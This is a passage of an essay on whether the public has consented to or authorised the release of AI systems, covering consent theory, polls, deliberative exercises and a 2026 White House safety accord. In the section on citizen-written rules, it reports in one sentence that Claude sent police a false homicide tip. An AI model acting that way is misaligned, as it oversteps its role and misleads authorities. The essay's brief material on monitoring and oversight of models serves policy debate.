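Suppose Ben's town votes 60 to 40 to let AI agents use doorbell footage, and Ben votes against it. He has plainly refused, but some defenders of democracy argue that anyone who takes part in an election accepts its result. Herbert Spencer mocked this idea in *Social Statics* (1851). He pointed out that, by this reasoning, a citizen consents whether he votes for the winner, votes for the loser or stays at home, so he has no way to refuse.

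Simmons accepts in his 1979 book that silence is sometimes consent. In his example, a chairman tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks, they have all agreed, because they know he is asking, they know when the chance to object will end, and objecting is easy and would do them little harm. AI companies have never asked the whole public for objections in this way, so the lack of mass protest isn't consent. Even if a company announced a deadline for objections, the people who objected would still be exposed to the risk.

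In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), Simmons argues that a government can be worth having and still have no right to rule a particular person, much as the man who weeded Stark's garden uninvited had no right to her money. Likewise, a release could be good for the world without having Ben's permission. Simmons concludes that existing governments have no right to rule most of their citizens. If he is right, a vote can't bind Ben to accept the agent, but the maker would also have no duty to obey a safety law merely because a legislature had passed it. Many political philosophers have therefore looked for a source of authority other than consent.

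### What a fair vote offers instead

Those who want a political procedure to stand in for consent hope it will provide procedural legitimacy, the authority a decision has because of how people made it, even for those who disagree with it. Thomas Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) derives this authority from equality. People disagree about what justice requires, and everyone is fallible and inclined to favour their own interests. Giving each person an equal vote treats them as equals in a way they can all see. If Ana's side ignored a vote it had lost, it would be putting its own judgement above Ben's, and Ben has the same reason to respect a vote he lost. But a majority can't use this authority to take away other people's votes or basic liberties, so a vote to let AI agents watch Ben in his bedroom would not settle whether they may do so.

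David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), thinks a procedure needs more than equal treatment to have authority. Tossing a coin also treats everyone equally, but nobody wants to make laws that way. The procedure must also tend to produce good decisions, and its defenders must be able to show this on grounds that all reasonable people can accept. A jury's verdict has authority because a trial is a decent way of finding out who is guilty, even though juries are sometimes wrong. Estlund also warns against the "expert/boss fallacy" of inferring that someone should be in charge because they know best. The engineers who built Ana's agent know more about it than anyone else, so the town should listen to them, but their knowledge doesn't entitle them to decide for Ben.

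Unforeseeable technology makes Estlund's standard hard to meet, and Condorcet's jury theorem shows why. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each independently has a 55% chance of getting it right. The majority will be right about 99.9% of the time, but that falls to less than 0.1% if each voter's chance is only 45%. Estlund doesn't rest his case on the theorem, and it gives little reason to trust a vote here, because nobody knows whether voters are more or less than 50% likely to be right about what an untested system will do. Their mistakes wouldn't be independent either, since most of them would learn about the system from the same few companies.

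But voters also have to decide how much danger to accept in exchange for cheaper insurance or new medicines. That part of the question isn't factual, and engineers have no special expertise in it.

Estlund also suggests that a refusal sometimes doesn't count. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help her with the injured, and he says he won't take orders from her. Since he ought to accept her authority, his refusal doesn't free him from it. Estlund calls this normative consent. It might support a duty to obey an emergency regulator, but it gives much weaker support to an AI developer, which could usually avoid the emergency by waiting. Some wrongful refusals also still count. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the patient is wrong to refuse.

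### Consent by proxy

In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983), Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as an experiment on society and proposed that its subjects should give informed consent. They set two conditions for cases where the individuals are hard to identify. The information a rational person would need must be widely published in understandable form, and a group must consent on behalf of many people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to the risk.

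Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, asks whether the group has to be unanimous. If it does, one member can block a technology however large its benefits. If a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is still informed consent.

Some arithmetic supports his objection. Suppose 10% of the public would refuse, and the organisers pick the group at random. A group of 12 has about a 28% chance (0.9^12) of containing no objectors, and a group of 100 has about a 0.003% chance (0.9^100). A small group may therefore be unanimous only because the draw missed the objectors, while a large group will almost never be unanimous. If a majority is enough, the group of 100 will almost certainly approve, against the wishes of one person in ten.

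Martin and Schinzinger could avoid a random draw by giving each set of interests its own group. Ben would belong with people who travel a lot, and Ana with people who want cheaper insurance. But then either each group would have a veto or some groups would outvote others, so the same problem would return. Van de Poel suggests that the majority version may be justified anyway, as a different way of respecting people's autonomy. He replaces the demand for informed consent with a broader set of conditions drawn from the ethics of medical research.

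*Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) is an earlier and more detailed comparison of medicine and technology. Asveld observes that medicine has one main aim, health, which hardly anyone disputes, while technology serves many aims that people often dispute. Opponents of antennas for a new generation of mobile phones, for example, complained that the old ones were good enough and that the new ones were "games-antennas for addicted consumers". The risks of medicine also tend to be less uncertain, because researchers test new products in controlled settings and often only qualified people may prescribe or use them.

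Asveld concludes that consent to technology needs a more extensive procedure than consent to medicine but should give each individual less power to decide. A patient mostly needs protection from deceit and coercion, since she already wants to get better. For technology, the public should also be able to discuss whether a product is worth having. So Ben would get a say in whether agents should shop for insurance this way, but not a veto.

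AI doesn't fit neatly on either side of this comparison. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, begins *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) with the diseases AI could cure. Almost everyone wants those cures. But the same general-purpose model that helps a biologist can also rank Ben's house below Ana's, so agreeing on the cures doesn't mean agreeing on everything else the model does.

Green is concerned about bystanders and wants "societal informed consent" to AI. He thinks elected officials should look after the public's interests here, as they already do in matters such as crime and foreign policy, because otherwise he expects the companies' lawyers to decide. His argument about who should act is persuasive, but he mostly calls for a national conversation, which has no agreed point at which the public has refused consent. Ordinary elections don't provide one either, because people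 who choose a candidate for her views on taxes and schools haven't said what they think about AI agents.

### What the public would need to know

Van de Poel's other objection to Martin and Schinzinger, that the information a rational person would need may not exist yet, is harder to answer. He notes that researchers in medicine usually know at least the possible effects, even if they don't always know how likely those effects are. If the public has to know what a system will do before authorising it, the public can never authorise a system whose capabilities cannot be foreseen.

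Legislatures often deal with a similar difficulty by authorising a person or a rule instead of an outcome. When they let a central bank set interest rates, they know who will choose the rates, for what purpose and within what limits, but not what the rates will be. Sheehan's diner did much the same when she let a friend order for her. Voters deciding on an AI regulator would likewise need to know whom it answers to, what it can stop, what companies must tell it and how voters can remove its head if she does badly, all of which they could learn in advance. Christiano's view of democracy fits this arrangement well, since he thinks citizens should choose a society's aims and leave much of the choice of means to officials and experts.

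A rule alone might have protected Ben. The town could have forbidden agents to work out when other people's houses are empty, even if it didn't predict that any agent would try, but somebody would have had to think of the rule. A vaguer rule, such as a ban on using bystanders' information against them, would cover more surprises but cause more arguments about what it meant. A regulator could deal with harms the rules missed. It would have been no better than the maker at foreseeing the dossier, but once the dossier came to light in June, it could have ordered the maker to disconnect the camera tool without Ana's permission or a lawsuit from Ben.

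A regulator that acts only after harm occurs can't protect people from a disaster that nobody survives. For the most dangerous systems, the public would have to let the regulator refuse a release, for instance when the developer can't show any limit on the possible loss. That would put the burden of not knowing the risk on the developer, who is best able to investigate it.

Even a well-designed procedure can go wrong if companies hide what they know. A vote on a new model would be worth little if its maker had hidden failed tests, for much the same reason that consent fails when a researcher hides risk C. Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), argues that those who use opaque computer systems to exercise power must explain themselves to the democratic community as a whole, as well as to the individuals affected. Citizens can't otherwise judge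 whether the power is legitimate or whether the right people hold it. This duty is broader than the duty to disclose a product's risks to its buyers, so Ben could demand an explanation even though he has never bought anything from the maker.

### One country's vote and everyone else's risk

A town can vote on its own doorbells. But if Americans, who are only about 4% of the world's population, voted to release a model that endangered the world, they would be deciding for everyone else too. People elsewhere would be in Ben's position, but without the vote he had.

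Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) explains why the intuitive principle of giving a vote to everyone whom a decision affects doesn't easily produce a fair boundary. Who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and nobody knows that before the vote. Goodin therefore argues that the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would mean letting virtually everyone in the world vote on practically everything. AI adds a further difficulty, because even after the vote nobody knows what the system will be able to do, or to whom.

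Since a world vote is unlikely, Goodin considers what might replace it, such as limiting a country's power to affect outsiders or compensating them when it does. As noted earlier, compensation does not work for an extinction. Limits are more promising, and countries have some practice with them. Under the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on environmental harm, a country planning a project such as a large power station must notify any neighbour it could seriously affect and let people there comment, but the neighbour gets no veto. If the same rule applied to a dangerous AI system, every other country would count as an affected neighbour.

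The problem already arises on a smaller scale. In 2025 California's elected legislature passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) observes that how California implements the law affects AI governance in the rest of the United States and around the world. A disclosure law probably does people outside California more good than harm, but they had no vote on it, and they would have had none if California had chosen to do nothing.

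A refusal would also affect people in other countries. If Americans voted against developing a system that could find new medicines, patients abroad would go without them. Another country might also build the system instead, perhaps less carefully, which is one of Amodei's main reasons for opposing a pause. Voters should take that possibility seriously, but it doesn't show that a company should make the decision for them.

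### What developers and their critics want

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Seeking scientific consensus first is sensible, because the public could then decide with far better information than it has today. But buy-in could mean a favourable poll, a referendum or an act of a legislature, and the signatories don't specify a threshold or a country. The choice matters because a poll records attitudes, and approval doesn't by itself give anyone permission, just as I can be delighted that you borrowed my car without having agreed to it.

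Amodei has repeatedly accepted that companies like his lack a mandate. In a November 2025 "60 Minutes" interview, Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," and added that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* also includes the second remark.

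In a September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate with government support, and that democratic governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI without people in control), and slower progress at the frontier generally. All five are rules or overseers, so a legislature could adopt them without predicting what any model will do.

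On Amodei's account, the public helps decide how to develop AI, but the company decides whether to continue. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop".

In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026), Garrison Lovely argues that a legitimate democratic process for a technology as transformative as AI would begin by deciding whether to build it. He quotes a September interview in which Amodei said he would accept oversight by "the right combination" of elected governments, because one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could. Amodei thought this would be "the work of years", but Lovely points out that Amodei has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. Amodei gives a good reason for not handing the technology to a single president,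 but a poor answer to the mismatch in timing.

Lovely also says that no public would vote to build a technology designed to replace its labour. Asking people would test this prediction. If they voted yes, his complaint about democracy would be much weaker, though a system could still be too dangerous to build.

Torres's complaint about unilateral deployment is also stronger when it is about the lack of political authorization instead of individual consent. Drivers don't have everyone's consent either, but they are bound by speed limits, licensing and insurance rules that elected legislatures made for driving. AI companies must obey general laws on fraud and hacking, and a few newer laws such as SB 53, but much less of the law was written for their riskiest activities.

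The day after OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model in September 2026 over safety concerns, Altman told CNBC that the company needed to make confident safety cases "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A good safety case could be extremely useful to a regulator or a voter. As he describes it, however, the company decides whether the case is good enough, and the public is expected to worry less.

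### Why a vote may be unnecessary

Nobody held a vote on electricity, the car or the internet, and most people are glad to have them. Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) generalises from such cases. He thinks that people should be free to try new technologies by default and that society can deal with most problems as they appear.

There are strong arguments for allowing a new technology to be sold without first putting it to a vote. Voters in 1900 could not have foreseen suburbs, ambulances or traffic deaths, so a vote on the car would have measured their guesses. A market also lets Ana buy an AI agent while her sister refuses one, whereas a vote imposes a single answer on both. If a product injures someone, a court can make its maker compensate them. Legislatures can also intervene at any time. When elected representatives know about a technology and choose to leave it alone,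 that is arguably a democratic decision too, made by people voters can replace.

This last argument is better than the old one about tacit consent, because a legislature has a recognised way of making decisions and its members are paid to follow public matters. But it depends on the legislature learning enough in time to act. A company that withholds its most worrying test results can't then treat the legislature's silence as approval.

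Unforeseen harm to bystanders is particularly hard for markets and courts to deal with. Ben wasn't a customer, so he couldn't refuse to buy the product. In an ordinary negligence case, a court would often ask whether the maker could reasonably have foreseen the kind of harm he suffered, and the maker might win because nobody had foreseen it. A legislature could fix this by making companies pay for such harm whether or not they were careless.

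Elected legislatures created agencies that must approve new drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors before people use them, although no country held a referendum on each one. Thierer would allow inventions by default, except where someone can make a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. That default seems about right for a shopping agent. But the leaders of the companies building the most advanced models describe the danger as serious, so for those models the exception deserves at least as much attention as the default.

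### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The two-page text creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

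Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of control that the companies committed to. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking during training and deployment. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. A committee of independent board members will receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

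The accord is closer to a promise than to an authorisation. The companies promised to check their own work, but no voter or legislature gave them permission to expose anyone to the remaining risk, and the accord gives nobody outside a company the power to block a release. Trump compared the document to a constitution and stressed that "I signed it as president", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, but a constitution establishes who may make which decisions, and on whose authority.

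Trump's phrase "morally binding" is accurate on this reading. A company that broke its word would wrong the people who relied on it, but they couldn't make it comply. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

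The accord is still better than no commitments. Outside auditors may find faults that a company's own staff missed, and a board committee that has received a written warning can't easily claim ignorance later. If the auditors' findings were made public, voters would also get some of the information they need. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord aims to balance regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation, because the American people bear the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions.

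Trump also said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement after consulting the industry. This comes closer to authorising an overseer, because voters elected the president who would choose one. Voters could judge the arrangement better if they knew what the overseer could order a company to do. That may be very little, since Trump promised on the same day that the government would not limit AI's development.

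The companies have since agreed to hire their outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Amodei likens evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. The signatories acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to write their commitments into law. Congress could then attach penalties, and American voters who thought the rules too weak or too strict could vote against the legislators who wrote them.

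## What publics have been asked and what they answered

Congress has not yet turned the White House accord into law, so American voters have no law to judge, and for now the best evidence of what they want comes from polls. A few organisers have also brought people together to discuss AI at length, and in November 2026 voters in dozens of American communities decided whether to restrict data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. AI companies and their critics could each cite some of these results as proof that the public has agreed or refused.

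### "Too fast"

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. An AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults in late September found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll used a panel recruited by random sampling and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The Associated Press story on the poll reports that 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

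Two earlier polls had similar results. One is in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The other, a January Fox News poll of registered voters, asked about the use of AI instead of its development.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labow, for AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
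| Fox News, January 2026 | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | – |

In the Pew poll, 16% of people said they were not sure. The share answering "too fast" was almost the same in the Pew and AP-NORC polls, but the other two answers together got 21% in Pew's and 35% in AP-NORC's. Perhaps many people who call the pace "about right" have no firm opinion and would say so if given the option. But the polls were seven months apart, so opinions may also have changed.

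Small differences between polls mean little. YouGov (2026) found in early May that 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast. When it asked a similar question about three weeks later, the figure was 71% among Democrats and lower among Republicans and independents, so the overall share must have been below 71%.

People who think AI is moving too fast may still want it. Anthropic (2026) published an online YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, conducted in late 2025. Of those surveyed, 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. Asked to pick the three best ways to make sure AI benefits humanity, 47% chose holding companies legally liable for harm, 44% chose putting safety before growth, and only 27% chose slowing development.

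### Rules, and who should make them

Support for more regulation is about as widespread as concern about the pace. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of respondents wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

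In Anthropic's survey, 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution. Slightly more, 20%, trusted the federal government, although 71% wanted government to be involved. Independent experts had the trust of 43%. So a majority seems to want the government to act but has little confidence that it will act well. But that is a poor reason to leave the decision to the companies, which people trust even less.

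British opinion is similar. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation, and 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The second question is closer to the problem of consent than a question about speed is, because a person can want somebody to have the power to stop a product without knowing what might go wrong with it.

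Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reaches much further, with interviews in 159 countries. But everyone interviewed was a Claude user who had accepted an invitation to talk, so it leaves out non-users like Ben.

### How wording changes the answer

Answers about competition with China depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, December 2025) reported that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development that managed the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Hardly anyone opposes being careful, and the careful option didn't mention any possible drawbacks.

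Other polls did mention the risk of falling behind. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 and found that a majority still supported stricter regulation when told that the United States might lose its lead. But in a Politico poll described by Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. These polls differ in date and sample as well as wording, so the wording may not explain the different results. A better test would randomly assign the wordings to people in a single sample.

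In the same Politico poll, 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. If they all meant this literally, it is surprising that so many would risk it to avoid falling behind. Some may think a Chinese system would be just as dangerous. Others may have agreed easily because "a real possibility" could mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance.

Who pays for a poll also matters. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies, and mandatory safety standards won whenever they were an option. The institute campaigns on AI policy, and a forced choice records an opinion even from people who have none. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had targeted. By Gold's account, voters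 of both parties wanted the public to decide AI's future, not "billionaires in Silicon Valley". If the pollster used that phrase, it probably encouraged that answer. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about.

*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei and colleagues, 2024) examines how researchers survey the public about AI, drawing on a review of 44 papers and a pilot survey in six countries. Tahaei and colleagues find that Western values and assumptions often shape the questions, and that researchers report their methods inconsistently. They urge caution about treating a survey as public engagement, though they don't conclude that surveys are useless.

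Pollsters also can't ask about dangers from capabilities that nobody has foreseen. Anthropic gave people a list of 20 possible harms, and the most common worries were job loss, dependence on AI for thinking, and misinformation. Anthropic notes that earlier technologies had already raised each of these fears. An open question such as "What worries you?" would let people add to the list, but only harms they had already thought of.

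### The expectations gap

People answering a poll have very different technologies in mind. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to American adults and its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

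*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives more detail on the method. The survey company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel, and 1,334 staff answered an internal poll. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but disagreed about the future.

The 39% figure for the public excludes people who said they didn't know, who made up 12–21% of the adults depending on the question. If 20% gave that answer here, about 31% of everyone asked (0.39 × 0.8) expected a Nobel-level discovery. Staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September, the figure for the public rose from 39% to 44%. OpenAI had published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem earlier that month, which may have changed some minds.

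Anthropic's staff may be too optimistic about AI's abilities, since people who expect great things from a technology are more likely to work on it. But they use the newest systems every day, and forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. If the staff are even roughly right, many people who tell a pollster they are comfortable with AI are thinking of something much weaker than what they will get. Even if answering a poll counted as consent, their answers couldn't authorise the stronger technology.

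Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. This suggests that the groups disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and less about what effects that would have. Better information might narrow the gap in their expectations, but it wouldn't necessarily make the public more willing to accept the result.

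### Using AI without approving of it

People's behaviour may be better evidence than their answers. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of American adults using AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about one in four adults now use chatbots daily.

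Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more but viewing it less favorably. In Pew's survey, more adults expected AI to have a negative effect than a positive one, both on themselves and on society.

The heaviest users are a better test because they have the most experience with AI and presumably benefit most from it. About 6% of respondents in Anthropic's survey used AI every day both at work and at home. They trusted AI companies more than other respondents did and were much less likely to want development slowed or stopped. Yet 74% of them wanted government involvement, compared with 71% of all respondents. Navigator Research also found that the heaviest users wanted more regulation.

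This is consistent. Someone can drive to work every day and still want speed limits. A worker may use an AI agent because her colleagues do and she would otherwise look slow, even if she would prefer that none of them had it. Her use shows that the agent is worth using in her circumstances, but shows little about whether she approves of them. The 38% who had never used AI in their personal lives can't have accepted it by using it.

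### Asking people to think it over

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that asked the public for more than quick, unprepared poll answers by letting people write the rules for a language model. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on proposed rules for a chatbot and could then add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

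Software then sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion. It scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probability that a member of each group would agree:

score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

The lowest score in the final list was about 0.72, which a statement could reach if 85% of each group agreed with it (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agreed, the statement would score 0.475 and fail, even if the first group was much larger. This scoring method protects a smaller group from being outvoted, but it also removes the most divisive questions. That is acceptable for a list of rules on how a chatbot should behave, but it would help less with deciding whether to release a dangerous model, because that decision has to be made even when people disagree.

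The organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without the filter had produced poor data. The filter made the answers better informed but less representative of everyone the model might affect.

One of the deleted statements was "The AI should report illegal activity". The organisers considered it irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything. In 2026, Claude sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. Deleting the statement was reasonable at the time, but it meant losing the public's view on whether AI should report illegal activity because the capability did not exist yet.

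Anthropic trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own. Huang and colleagues found that the model trained on the public's rules was less biased on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. But Anthropic was not obliged to use the public's rules in its products. It later added one principle from the exercise, about being accessible to people with disabilities, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It kept similar control over the outcome, making some of the changes their answers suggested and deciding against others.

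Deliberative polls do more to inform people. A sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts, then answers the questionnaire again. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one for Meta in 2023, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After the discussions, majorities in each country accepted human-like chatbots as long as users were informed. In 2024, Belgium's government convened a citizens' panel of 60 randomly chosen people, who spent three weekends discussing the future of AI in Europe. Meta and the Belgian government did not have to follow the advice these exercises produced.

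Time and evidence can make people more willing to accept an AI system they don't understand. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, describes two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who met for five days. For medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes, the jurors preferred an accurate system without explanations to a less accurate one with them. For screening job applicants or deciding how to deal with offenders, they generally gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy. The jurors could make these distinctions because the organisers told them how accurate each system was, but nobody could give a jury a similar figure for dangers that have not been discovered.

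Information can also make people less willing to accept AI. Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested this in *Artificial Intelligence in Government: Why People Feel They Lose Control* (2025), a survey experiment about AI in tax, welfare and law enforcement. Descriptions of greater efficiency increased people's trust but reduced their sense of control. When the descriptions emphasised that AI decisions might be hard to understand, challenge or reverse, both dropped sharply. An agency that asked the public only about faster service could therefore get approval that people would withdraw after a fuller description.

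### Votes on data centres

Ballot measures, unlike polls and panels, can have legal force. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

Opponents in these results mostly objected to electricity bills, water use and air pollution rather than to AI itself. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll in which 37% of people would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support falls to 23% if the centre adds $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it adds $50. The $5 increase therefore cuts support by more than a third, although it makes no difference to what AI can do.

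A vote on a data centre doesn't show what the voter thinks of AI's capabilities. Someone who loves her AI agent might vote against a noisy data centre next to her house, and someone who fears superintelligence might vote for it because it would bring the town tax revenue. The vote also doesn't have much effect on those capabilities, because a company refused by one town can build in another and sell the same model to people in both. The 41 places were not a random sample either, since measures like these are more likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised.

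The votes are still good evidence that people who told pollsters AI was the least of their concerns may well turn out to vote on a particular project that will affect them. They could also answer the question they were asked. Before voting, a town can find out roughly how much water and electricity a building will use, but not what the models inside will be able to do in five years.

### Whether opposition is refusal

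The 64% of Americans who think AI is developing too fast have not, strictly speaking, refused it. Refusing means saying no to a request for permission, and a pollster who asks about the pace of AI is not requesting permission on a company's behalf. Many of the 64% probably want AI to cure diseases and would accept it at a slower pace or under stricter rules.

But a company can lack permission even if nobody has refused it. People who have said nothing keep their rights, and even an ill-informed "no" carries weight, like the refugee's thumbs-down. Polls do make it harder for a company to claim that most people would agree to its present course if asked, since most of those asked say that it is going too fast. They also weaken the argument that a legislature's inaction shows voters are content, since two-thirds of voters want more regulation.

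A company could reply that the public is misinformed and would change its mind if it knew more. This may be true of some people, but the company would need evidence, and the experiment on government AI suggests that learning more could also move people the other way. Even if the polls changed, that would help the company with legislators more than with Ben. If 64% of Americans told pollsters that AI was developing at the right pace, none of them would have given an agent permission to work out when Ben's house was empty.

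## Staged release and the right to withdraw

People consent, vote and answer polls before anyone knows what an AI system will do. The maker of Ana's agent could instead release it gradually, watch what happens and stop if something goes wrong. The maker would then need less foresight, because mistakes matter less when it can undo them.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his wording of the first half: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". In January, the maker could have blocked camera tools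 and hardly anyone would have noticed. If insurers across the country came to set prices from agents' reports, blocking those tools would disrupt millions of policies.

AI may leave people less time to act than earlier technologies did. According to *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), generative AI has spread through workplaces and institutions faster than personal computers or the commercial internet.

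Collingridge thought people could manage the dilemma by choosing technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he called the cost of correcting a mistake its "control cost". When that cost was unknown in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money would be lost if they turned out badly. He also wanted societies to keep alternatives available. He distrusted projects with long lead times, huge units and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations and the American space shuttle.

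Frontier AI does well on one part of this test and badly on another. A company can quickly switch off a hosted model, meaning one that runs on computers the company controls. But stopping the whole industry may be very hard, because the data centres behind these models take years to build and their owners can't afford to leave them idle.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* recommends looking separately at what people know about a risk and how far they can control it. Gradual release can help with both, since early users reveal problems while the system still has few users. But the same article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, a phrase that fairly describes a general-purpose AI model.

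### Society as a laboratory

Van de Poel argues that a company is experimenting on society when it introduces a technology that nobody has much experience of using, whether or not it says so. Launching Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in computer, was an experiment in this sense, unlike building another bridge to a familiar design. After more than 50 years of use, nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, but storing its waste for up to 10,000 years still is.

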